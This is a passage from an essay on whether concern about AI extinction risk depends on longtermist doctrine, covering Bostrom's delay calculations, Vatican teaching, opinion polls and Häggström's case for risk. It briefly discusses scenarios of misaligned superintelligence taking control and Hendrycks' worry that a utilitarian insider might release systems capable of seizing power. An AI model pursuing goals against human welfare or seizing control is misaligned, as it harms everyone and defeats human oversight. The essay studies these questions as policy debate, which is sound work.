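A longtermist could justify the same programme more quickly by pointing to the trillions of people who might never live. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use that argument, because many citizens reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The argument could also justify imposing enormous burdens on citizens for tiny reductions in risk, as Cremer and Kemp feared.

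They write that such a government could pay scientists large salaries to abandon any research that was even slightly dangerous. It could also build sealed colonies, perhaps deep underground, and train the residents to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this, and its very cautious regulation might deprive people of cures for diseases. Shulman and Thornley call this policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

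This test concerns what voters would tolerate, while Rawls's concerns what reasonable citizens could accept, and voters sometimes tolerate injustice. But Shulman and Thornley also argue for restraint on moral grounds, saying that longtermists ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. Their programme does fairly well on either test, since its main justification is the citizens' own safety.

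Longtermists who don't simply add up future lives can avoid recommending too much spending, but a finance ministry can't use their concern for the future to decide when to stop. It can use cost-benefit analysis, though this means putting a price on life, which some people object to.

Shulman and Thornley would still give longtermism some influence, through what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. US agencies have sometimes counted the value people place on wilderness they will never visit. If longtermists persuaded Americans to contribute an average of $5 a year to refuges where survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on them. Officials would be acting on citizens' concerns and would not have to endorse longtermism themselves.

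There may be room for such persuasion. In one survey they cite, 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to this limit and not to lobby privately for more than they ask for publicly. This addresses the fear that longtermists would use the state to burden people alive today, but only if longtermists keep the commitment.

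They also argue that longtermists would lose little by it, because the best measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure reduces risk by less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 per cent. If safer research halves the chance of an outbreak, the overall risk falls by half a percentage point. But if early detection has already halved the chance that an outbreak leads to catastrophe, the same research reduces the overall risk by only a quarter of a point.

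This reasoning is plausible for spending on laboratories and research, but much less so for decisions about when to build superintelligence, where caution may lead to deaths.

### A year's delay

Total utilitarians hold the total view, on which a population is better the more well-being it contains. On a person-affecting view, a choice matters only for how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Killing everyone is wrong on both views, but they can have very different implications for how long to wait for a safer technology.

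Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. The delay would also give researchers time to reduce the chance that superintelligence kills everybody. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay saves lives in expectation if it cuts that chance by more than 60 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is slightly lower if the launch is risky, because some of those 60 million would have died in a failed launch anyway.

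For the total view, suppose extinction would also prevent 10^16 future lives, a figure Bostrom used in a 2013 article. Humanity could reach that number without settling space if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, with lives of a hundred years. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 60 million divided by 10^16, or 6 in a billion, which is more than a million times lower than the threshold before.

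The difference grows when the choice comes up again every year. Suppose the initial risk is 10 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If only people now alive count, the best choice is to wait about four years and then launch with a risk of about 6.6 per cent. On the total view, the best choice is to wait more than 130 years, if nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Everyone now alive would be dead by then, though an earlier launch would probably have saved them.

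These thresholds assume that superintelligence would end death, which is close to what transhumanists hope for. Someone who expects it to prevent only a tenth of deaths should accept a year's delay to cut the risk by just 0.075 percentage points. Transhumanism, one of the ideas in the bundle, can therefore strengthen the case for speed. A person who rejects the whole bundle may have more reason to wait than someone who expects to live for a thousand years.

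### Bostrom's case for the living

Bostrom did much to establish the argument from future lives, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it is not a safe choice for people alive today.

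He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises average life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

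That doesn't make a 97 per cent risk acceptable, since a higher average can come from a small chance of an enormous gain. The calculation also ignores the option of waiting. Bostrom adds this option, assuming that safety research reduces the risk each year while people keep dying of other causes. The table gives the delays he finds best when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

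| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same discount, and life is twice as good after launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Same again, with some aversion to gambling | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

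Long waits are unnecessary when safety progress is very fast, and often pointless when it is very slow. But with the 3 per cent discount, no improvement in the quality of life, a 50 per cent risk and no progress on safety, the best choice is never to launch. Even a calculation that ignores future generations can therefore support a permanent halt if the danger is great enough.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop AGI from the time between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the system and use it to help them. In his examples, they remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause before deployment is never more than about 16 months. His advice, "swift to harbor,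 slow to berth", is to move quickly to AGI and then slow down before deploying it widely.

Giving priority to the worst-off generally shortens the wait, because old or ill people have less time left. But if doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, people could wait longer. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military programmes, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

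Earlier work had found that how much risk is acceptable depends on whose interests count. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Patients choose whether to have surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population whether to build superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building it. This is a serious objection to using the calculation to justify a launch, because an average gain in life expectancy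 doesn't entitle a company to risk the lives of people who would refuse the gamble. Young, healthy people would often have good reason to refuse.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being rather than what they want. Many people want their grandchildren's grandchildren to exist, or want humanity to continue, and would turn down a thousand years of life even at a small fraction of the risks in the paper. Readers made similar complaints when they discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with Bostrom on the forum LessWrong. He replied that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as his considered view, but thought it worth working out as one part of a more complicated ethics. He added that governments act more as if they serve present citizens than all possible future people.

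Governments spend far more on people alive today, but it doesn't follow that their citizens are indifferent to extinction. The survey that Shulman and Thornley cite suggests that people's views on extinction are unsettled and depend on what they have been asked to think about. A calculation that leaves those views out isn't enough to settle a decision about superintelligence, though it can inform one.

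One LessWrong reader argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality. This argument is less persuasive, because on Bostrom's figures the gamble raises life expectancy only if the chance of success is above about 3 per cent, and alchemy's chance was lower than that.

More damagingly, the model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To make the average remaining lifespan 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, which is 200 million in a population of 8 billion. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. The actual rate is lower because most people are still decades from old age.

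The error changes the results a lot. With a 20 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of eight months. If 0.75 per cent of people die each year instead, the same formula gives about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But the short delay results much more from a simplification about when people die than from the decision to count only the living.

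Haggstrom suspects that the restriction to existing people also lets Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will draw anyway. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution posted in February 2026 under the title *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, opens with the surgery comparison but leaves out the warning that the analysis supports no particular policy. People who want faster development could easily quote the comparison without the warning. That would misuse the paper, which never establishes how large the risk is or how quickly research can reduce it.

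### Concern and sacrifice

People can want governments to prevent extinction, and accept substantial sacrifices to that end, without being longtermists. The first premise of the charge is therefore false if it means that any concern about AI safety requires longtermism. Critics have a better case when a policy would be expected to do people alive today more harm than good.

Suppose again that safe superintelligence would end all deaths, and that a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction by only 0.01 percentage point. On average the delay saves 800,000 people now alive, but up to 60 million die during it. Ordinary concern for the living counts heavily against the delay. On the total view, it also saves a trillion future lives on average and is clearly justified. An advocate who supported it on those grounds would be asking people to give up their own lives, or their parents' lives, for the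 sake of people who might never exist, and citizens who reject the total view could fairly object.

Few advocates accept figures like these. If Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares are right about the danger, the worldwide ban on advanced AI that they want would deprive the living of very little, however extreme it looks, because the cures would never arrive even without a ban. Other advocates doubt that superintelligence would end ageing, so they see less to lose by waiting. How much people would sacrifice under a policy therefore depends on disputed forecasts as well as on values, and an advocate can support even a very strict policy without being a longtermist.

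## Who shares the concern

An argument that does not rely on longtermism might still convince only longtermists. Defenders of AI safety therefore also make the factual claim that religious believers, conservatives, socialists and people with no particular philosophy all fear a catastrophe from advanced AI. If this is true, critics will find it hard to treat the fear as one movement's creed, and limits on AI might then win an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense.

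Many people who dislike AI don't help the defenders' case. A screenwriter who wants payment when a company trains a model on her scripts, for example, may not fear extinction. Only people who fear disaster on a very large scale and have not been influenced by the bundle support the claim.

### The Vatican

The Catholic Church, whose own comprehensive doctrine did not come from Silicon Valley, takes the concern seriously. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI from the last months of Pope Francis's papacy, mentions "existential risk" in a passage about weapons. It argues that machines that can kill precisely on their own are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. It says that some AI researchers therefore fear for the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself, and that this danger "demands serious attention".

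The argument draws on the Second Vatican Council's teaching about war and does not mention the number of people who might live in the far future. A Catholic who accepts it can fear extinction while rejecting transhumanism completely. But the next paragraph calls the risks of AI "theoretical" and treats its misuse by malicious people as more pressing. The note's main concern about AGI is that people will commit idolatry by looking to it for meaning that only God can provide.

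Francis's successor, Leo XIV, said much more about transhumanism in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He compares transhumanism and posthumanism to an archipelago, whose islands are distinct but lie in a common sea of assumptions about technology and the need to transcend the human condition. This is close to Brennan's view that the TESCREAL label refers to a recurring set of assumptions. Leo also agrees with Gebru and Torres that such ideas are part of the background in some centres of technological power. He writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", and objects that people who regard the human being as something to perfect or surpass will more easily accept that some lives are worth less. They may then justify "necessary sacrifices" by the most vulnerable.

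Leo wants strong limits on AI too. He calls for robust laws, independent oversight and sometimes a slower pace. He says politics must be able to slow things down "when everything is accelerating". He wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means ending the commercial and military race to build ever more powerful systems. He is wary of alignment, because he thinks a more moral machine is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few".

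Leo even shares one of the safety researchers' main premises. He observes that developers "cultivate" today's systems more than they build them, and that nobody fully understands how they work inside. Safety researchers often cite this as a reason to fear losing control, while Leo takes it as a reason for more science and more moral discernment.

Pope Leo XIV does not discuss extinction by AI in his encyclical. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, calls its failure to discuss misaligned superintelligence its worst flaw. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* makes a similar complaint, noting that the Church had discussed AGI and catastrophic risk only the year before. It also cites a warning by Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, that nobody should develop superintelligence without sufficient oversight.

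Campaigners for a pause in AI development claimed the pope as an ally. PauseAI's *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo* highlights his wish to prevent technology "from dominating humanity". The quotation is accurate, but in the next sentence Leo explains that he means freeing technology from monopolies and opening it to debate. A reader who knows PauseAI's usual concerns could easily think he meant machines seizing power.

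The Church clearly wants limits on AI for its own reasons, but its record on extinction is mixed. Some of its reasons would not satisfy Rawls. Leo holds that people truly become "more than human" only through God's grace, and a ban on human enhancement based on this belief would be like the Sunday closing law whose sponsor cited only scripture. But his demand that someone always be answerable for an automated decision can be justified without theology.

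### Opponents of transhumanism on the right and left

Joe Allen covers technology for *War Room*, the programme hosted by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023). He treats merging people with machines as both a spiritual and a political threat. That puts him at odds with accelerationists such as Andreessen, although Bannon and Andreessen have both supported Trump. He also disagrees with safety advocates who hope for a safe posthuman future.

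Some socialist politicians have proposed measures similar to the moratorium that Torres supports. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have no evident interest in colonising space, introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in September 2026. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a LessWrong post, noted the proposal that week.

Sanders worries about more than safety. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes another bill, which he proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passes laws to make AI safe, share out its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. The article criticises the bill's drafting and suggests that this kind of populism is not working out as traditional safety advocates had hoped.

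Other critics of the industry want strict rules and think talk of superintelligence gets in the way of them. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms. They write that they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions, whether optimistic or pessimistic, undermine effective governance. People who hold this view would support many safety laws, but it would be wrong to count them among those who fear extinction.

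### Hendrycks and Williams

Dan Hendrycks is harder for critics of AI safety to classify. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 public warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". But in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that total utilitarianism, which he says is common among the people who develop AI, threatens human survival.

Hendrycks starts from the impartiality of total utilitarianism, which counts a given amount of well-being equally whichever species enjoys it. AI systems may one day have experiences, and if they could get more pleasure than people do from the same resources, giving them those resources would maximize total well-being. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that turns resources into pleasure with enormous efficiency, and Hendrycks thinks somebody might build one.

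He cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit study, which considers a compromise that would give such beings 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. He also reports that Bostrom's institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humans died out and happy AIs filled the galaxy, the loss would be huge in terms of hx-risk but negligible in terms of x-risk.

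Hendrycks fears that the people he names would risk human extinction, though he allows that perhaps none of them wants it. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge of everything, a utilitarian who thought the decision would deprive AIs of vast happiness might be tempted to release systems capable of taking control.

His evidence about the companies is thin. Part of it is a guess by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that a further 5 per cent, the accelerationists, would accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Much of the rest is about who once shared a house, who married whom and who has roots in effective altruism. None of this shows what anyone would do with a dangerous model, and neither did the similar connections that Gebru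 and Torres drew.

The essay is much better evidence about its author, Hendrycks. He fears extinction and wants governments to act, but he rejects total utilitarianism, the moral theory that critics most often see behind such fears. He fears extinction partly because other people hold that theory. If concern about existential risk depended on total utilitarianism, his position would be inconsistent.

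As a remedy, he suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the government might block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats" within companies. He would also like AI systems to follow common-sense morality, and offers a theory called Eigenism, in which each person's concern for others depends on how closely they are connected. But many reasonable people would reject Eigenism too, and public reason restricts the grounds on which a state makes basic laws, not the philosophy of a company's employees. A law requiring permission to release a dangerous system would stop reckless utilitarians and reckless Eigenists alike, without any inquiry into their beliefs.

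Williams, whose call for humanists to lead appeared in the same magazine, thinks effective altruists are in no position to stop AI. This is almost the reverse of the administration's complaint that they are trying to hold it back.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The broadest public alliance so far formed around the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

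The signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. So did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Bannon and Robinson differ politically, and neither is known as a transhumanist.

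Critics can point out that the organiser belongs to the AI safety community, and that its staff wrote the text and looked for prominent people to sign it. But signing a petition doesn't mean adopting its author's philosophy.

A bigger problem is that the statement's introduction gives several reasons for concern: people becoming economically obsolete, losses of freedom, dignity and control, threats to national security, and possible extinction. Someone could sign because of any one of these, so the list of names shows that people with very different outlooks support the same ban, but not that they all fear the same disaster.

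### What the polls found

Opinion polls reach people who would never sign a petition. Several American pollsters asked about AI in the autumn of 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation put the subject in the news.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll conducted for Politico by Public First, which surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 per cent called it almost certain, 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate. Forty-eight per cent said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue because of the benefits.

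CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The highest figure for concern, 73 per cent, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. It found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Respondents also favoured requiring companies developing AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, by 86 per cent to 9 per cent.

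Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the results of a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 8 October. Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

Few people have studied longtermist philosophy, so hardly any of these people can be longtermists by conviction. The finding that a majority of a national sample worries about survival is therefore strong evidence that the worry doesn't require the bundle. It is weaker evidence about what people would do about that worry.

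### A growing political divide

American liberals and conservatives have become more divided in their support for the defenders' claim. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 per cent among liberals and was 44 per cent among conservatives.

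Other polls found gaps of various sizes. One was the Economist survey of 18–21 September in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| View | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | YouGov |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | YouGov |
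| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | The Express Tribune |
| Pause development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | The Express Tribune |
| AI risks are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters of Democrats | About half of Republicans | Fortune |

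The rows use different questions and different groups, so only the two from 2023 and 2026 can be compared to show a change over time. Each view in the table has support from sizeable shares of conservatives and Republicans. The Associated Press and NORC also found that most people in both parties thought it important to keep AI under human control. Republicans attached more importance than Democrats to competing with countries such as China, which may explain why Republicans are less eager to slow down.

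The trend still makes an overlapping consensus harder to reach. In 2023 a politician could have raised the subject without seeming to take sides. If concern becomes a mark of belonging to one party, people in the other may reject it for that reason alone, and a new majority may repeal laws the previous one passed.

### Researchers and effective altruists

People who work on AI safety are much less varied than people who worry about it. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,500 effective altruists in the 2019 EA Survey. Roughly four in five leaned towards consequentialism, a far larger share than among the philosophers in the survey that Cremer and Kemp cited. More than eight in ten of the effective altruists were not religious, and about seven in ten placed themselves on the left or centre-left.

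In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers and a larger group of effective altruists. Both groups leaned left, with very few conservatives. People chose whether to answer these surveys, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the pattern fits the close-knit community that Ahmed and colleagues described.

Olvera (2026), a former diplomat who went to an effective altruism conference in 2017, complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that the public is judging the movement by its loudest minority. She emphasizes its malaria nets and its early funding of campaigns to build more housing. She also says many members do not believe that AI will kill everyone, including some who work on AI safety. This is a member's impression and she gives no count, but if she is right, even accepting effective altruism doesn't commit a person to that forecast.

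*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, a broader group than safety researchers. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, they gave a median answer of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Most people invited didn't reply, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The estimates also predate three years of rapid progress.

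More recently, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the main Western AI developers had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. The signatories included senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They know the technology well, but a critic would expect these firms to employ believers, so their signatures are weak evidence that people with other worldviews share the concern.

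Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They found a great deal of work on practical problems with existing systems, such as how to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier and how to work out why a model gave a particular answer. They argue that this work continues older traditions of engineering safety, and that presenting the whole field as a response to existential risk drives away people who doubt that risk.

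Their finding matches Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers and is a good answer to critics who treat AI safety as a single creed. But defenders cannot also use it to show that many kinds of people fear catastrophe, because an engineer who makes image classifiers more reliable may not fear catastrophe.

### Shallow answers and borrowed ones

Critics have good reasons to discount the polls. People can tell an interviewer they are somewhat concerned about human survival without committing themselves to anything, and nearly half of Quinnipiac's 73 per cent chose that answer. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 48 per cent wanted a pause. At least 15 per cent of those questioned saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. They may have thought that a pause would fail or that the benefits justified the risk, but some probably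 hadn't connected the two questions.

The choice of options also affects the results. Politico offered people a pause or continued development, and 48 per cent chose the pause. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. The Politico result alone is therefore weak evidence of a mandate to halt the industry.

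The answers still have some value. People's views on taxes and foreign policy are often shallow too, and governments take them into account anyway. The 86 per cent who favoured safety standards had at least heard that the standards might slow development. But slower development is abstract, and pollsters would learn more by asking whether people would accept a two-year delay to a cancer drug, or a Chinese lead in military AI, in return for a given reduction in risk.

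The critics also complain that people may be repeating what the movement told them. All the autumn polls came after Coxon's warning, and *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes how that warning turned a few public statements into a great many. In a preference cascade, people discover that others share an opinion they had kept to themselves, and begin to voice it. On this account, the publicity revealed a fear that already existed, though Torres, who saw a coordinated effort behind the coverage, might say that the publicity created it.

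Earlier polls support the first explanation, though not decisively. More than four in ten liberals and conservatives were already concerned in 2023, but that year also had open letters and headlines. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed from March, so the publicity does not seem to have made people gloomier about AI in general. But that question didn't mention extinction, and answers to one that did might have changed much more.

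People also do not seem to be simply accepting what the industry says. Three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26 per cent attributed the warnings to marketing.

If a million people fear AI because they all read the same warning, their number adds almost nothing to the evidence that the warning is true. Defenders shouldn't cite polls as if each respondent had examined the matter. But legitimacy doesn't require citizens to discover a danger for themselves. Most people learned from doctors that smoking causes cancer, and a Catholic and a socialist can each have their own reasons for wanting to prevent it. An overlapping consensus needs the values to come from different doctrines, even if everyone learned the facts from the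 same source.

### Different fears

Many people who want limits on AI worry more about humans misusing it than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent said they were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33 per cent who chose autonomous AI agents. The Vatican also ranked human misuse as the greater danger in 2025.

Jobs are another large worry. In the poll that Fortune carried, Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect the workforce as to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and said that people relate to it. A pollster could reasonably count him as worried about jobs, extinction, or both.

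The mix of allies helps safety advocates win votes, but it also means they can infer less from winning. A union leader who supports a pause may be satisfied by a law that guarantees retraining and does nothing about loss of control. The pope might welcome a treaty on autonomous weapons that did not cover superintelligence. Such allies support a particular limit because of a harm they can already see, and they may lose interest once somebody deals with that harm.

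Haggstrom disagrees with what Leo says about wage labour, but would readily forgive it for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies and reckless accelerationists. He does not forgive the missing discussion of existential risk, which seems too important for him to ignore even in an ally.

### Consensus or truce

Rawls distinguished a consensus from a truce by asking what each group would do if it became dominant. Suppose researchers demonstrate, to almost every scientist's satisfaction, that they can build a superintelligence that people will always be able to correct or switch off. The alliance would quickly break up, because some of the scientists who signed the Statement on Superintelligence would probably want to go ahead. Leo would still object to any attempt to surpass humanity, and Allen would still object to merging people with machines. Theusch's job would still be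 at risk.

That alone would not prove that it had been a truce. Rawls's consensus concerns principles, and people who share a principle can disagree about a law when the facts change. These allies might share the principle that nobody may expose everyone else to a serious risk of death without the public's permission. The Statement comes close to this by making both safety and public support conditions for lifting the ban.

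The allies hold this principle only if they would follow it against their own wishes. A transhumanist who had waited years for safe superintelligence would have to accept the result if the public still voted no. Allen would have to accept the result if the public voted yes, though he could go on campaigning against it, as Rawls's Catholics do after losing a vote on abortion. If each would defy a vote that went against them, they have only a truce, however friendly it looks now.

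Pollsters could test some of this now by asking supporters of a ban to give their reasons in their own words, and then whether they would still support it if their particular worry went away. They could also describe an AI regulator and tell half the respondents that the party they oppose would appoint its head. People who support the regulator only when their own party runs it do not accept the principle it is meant to enforce. Researchers could also interview the same people repeatedly to see which concerns last after news coverage fades.

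Votes in Congress would be better evidence, because legislators and lobbyists have to give something up. The data-centre bill combines safety with redistribution and electricity prices, so support for it reveals little about which of these matter to its backers. If Congress voted on the safety rules alone, unions and environmental groups would have to decide whether to back a law that gave them nothing else. Safety advocates would face the same choice over a bill that protected jobs and ignored loss of control.

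Conservatives have now heard a president most of them support call the danger a hoax, so YouGov's next poll will be the nearest thing to a natural test of how firmly they hold their concern about AI. If the share who are concerned falls well below 44 per cent, many of them probably held it only weakly. If it stays at about that level, Bannon and Allen will have a better claim to speak for conservatives whose fear of AI is lasting and who have never seen any value in effective altruism.

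## Whether the disagreement is about doctrine or about facts

Leo XIV, Joe Allen and Dan Hendrycks each reject a large part of the bundle, and Rawls would readily have counted their objections as reasonable. That settles half of the critics' second premise, that reasonable people may reject these ideas. The other half, that the ideas form a comprehensive doctrine, is truer of some ideas than of others. Even if it were true of all of them, a warning about AI might consist mostly of factual claims, which are not a moral doctrine.

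### How much of life each view covers

Rawls looked at how many of life's values a view covers and how tightly it connects them. Transhumanism fits his definition best. Transhumanists see ageing and death as problems to solve, and they have views on the body, parenthood and what humanity should hope to become. Religions have teachings on the same subjects, which helps explain why Leo treats transhumanism as a rival. But transhumanism is loosely organised, and in Rawls's terms it is partially comprehensive. Hughes is on the left and the Extropians leaned libertarian, so a shared hope of defeating death evidently doesn't settle most political questions.

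Singularitarianism is partly a prediction, and someone can expect machines to bring an abrupt break in history and still dread it. Extropianism adds a politics and modern cosmism adds a purpose for the universe, but people who lobby for AI laws rarely profess either.

Effective altruism is harder to classify. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, deliberately defines it without any claim about how much people must sacrifice. By that definition, a Methodist could be an effective altruist by giving a tenth of her income to malaria charities, while taking the rest of her outlook from her church. Loi and colleagues think that most practitioners believe more than this, including that helping others should rest on impartial calculation. Effective altruism is at least partially comprehensive for its most committed members, who choose their careers, diets and charities by its reasoning,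 but not for someone like the Methodist, who uses it only to choose charities.

Longtermism covers much less of life, since it has little to do with friendship, family or good character. Loi and colleagues accept its claim that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but reject the calculations by which vast numbers of future people outweigh everyone alive. Rawls accepted the first claim too, and his principle of "just savings" requires each generation to leave the next enough to maintain just institutions. Reasonable citizens dispute the calculations, and on Gaus's test that disqualifies them as a basis for law, however little of life they cover.

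The rationalist community mainly teaches a way of forming beliefs. Its members try to state their confidence as a probability, revise it when evidence comes in, and distrust their own motives. They also have ideals of character, such as the twelve virtues of rationality that Yudkowsky listed. People with very different aims could adopt all of this. Outsiders most often reject the habit of assigning probabilities to events that have never happened. That objection is more troublesome for safety advocates than any objection to transhumanism, because it applies to their forecasts as well as their values.

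### The claims in the warning

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, set out the basic case for existential risk from AI as three claims:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world.
2. Developers can do this in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless someone makes sure that the machine's goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

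These are claims about what can happen and what probably will. To have a reason to act on them, a legislator only has to add that it would be terrible if a machine killed or took control of everyone, which hardly anyone disputes.

Häggström concedes that his argument for the possibility of a machine more intelligent than humans assumes a naturalistic worldview. He reasons that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, so engineers should be able to match it and then improve on it. Many religious people reject naturalism, and a critic could say that the argument therefore depends on a doctrine. But the claim is about what a machine can do, so a Catholic who believes that no machine will ever have a soul, or truly understand anything, can still accept that one might outwit him. As machines come to do more of what people do, he can also judge their abilities by observation, without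 a theory of the mind.

Safety researchers often support the claim about goals with another philosophical assumption, the orthogonality thesis, that a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström answers that they confuse facts with values, since a machine might understand human morality perfectly without sharing it. Some philosophers hold that anyone who fully understood what is right would want to do it, and they could reasonably reject the thesis, though they would have to admit that clever people often behave badly. Safety advocates need only the weaker claim that training might produce a very capable system with harmful goals, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

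### Why forecasters disagree

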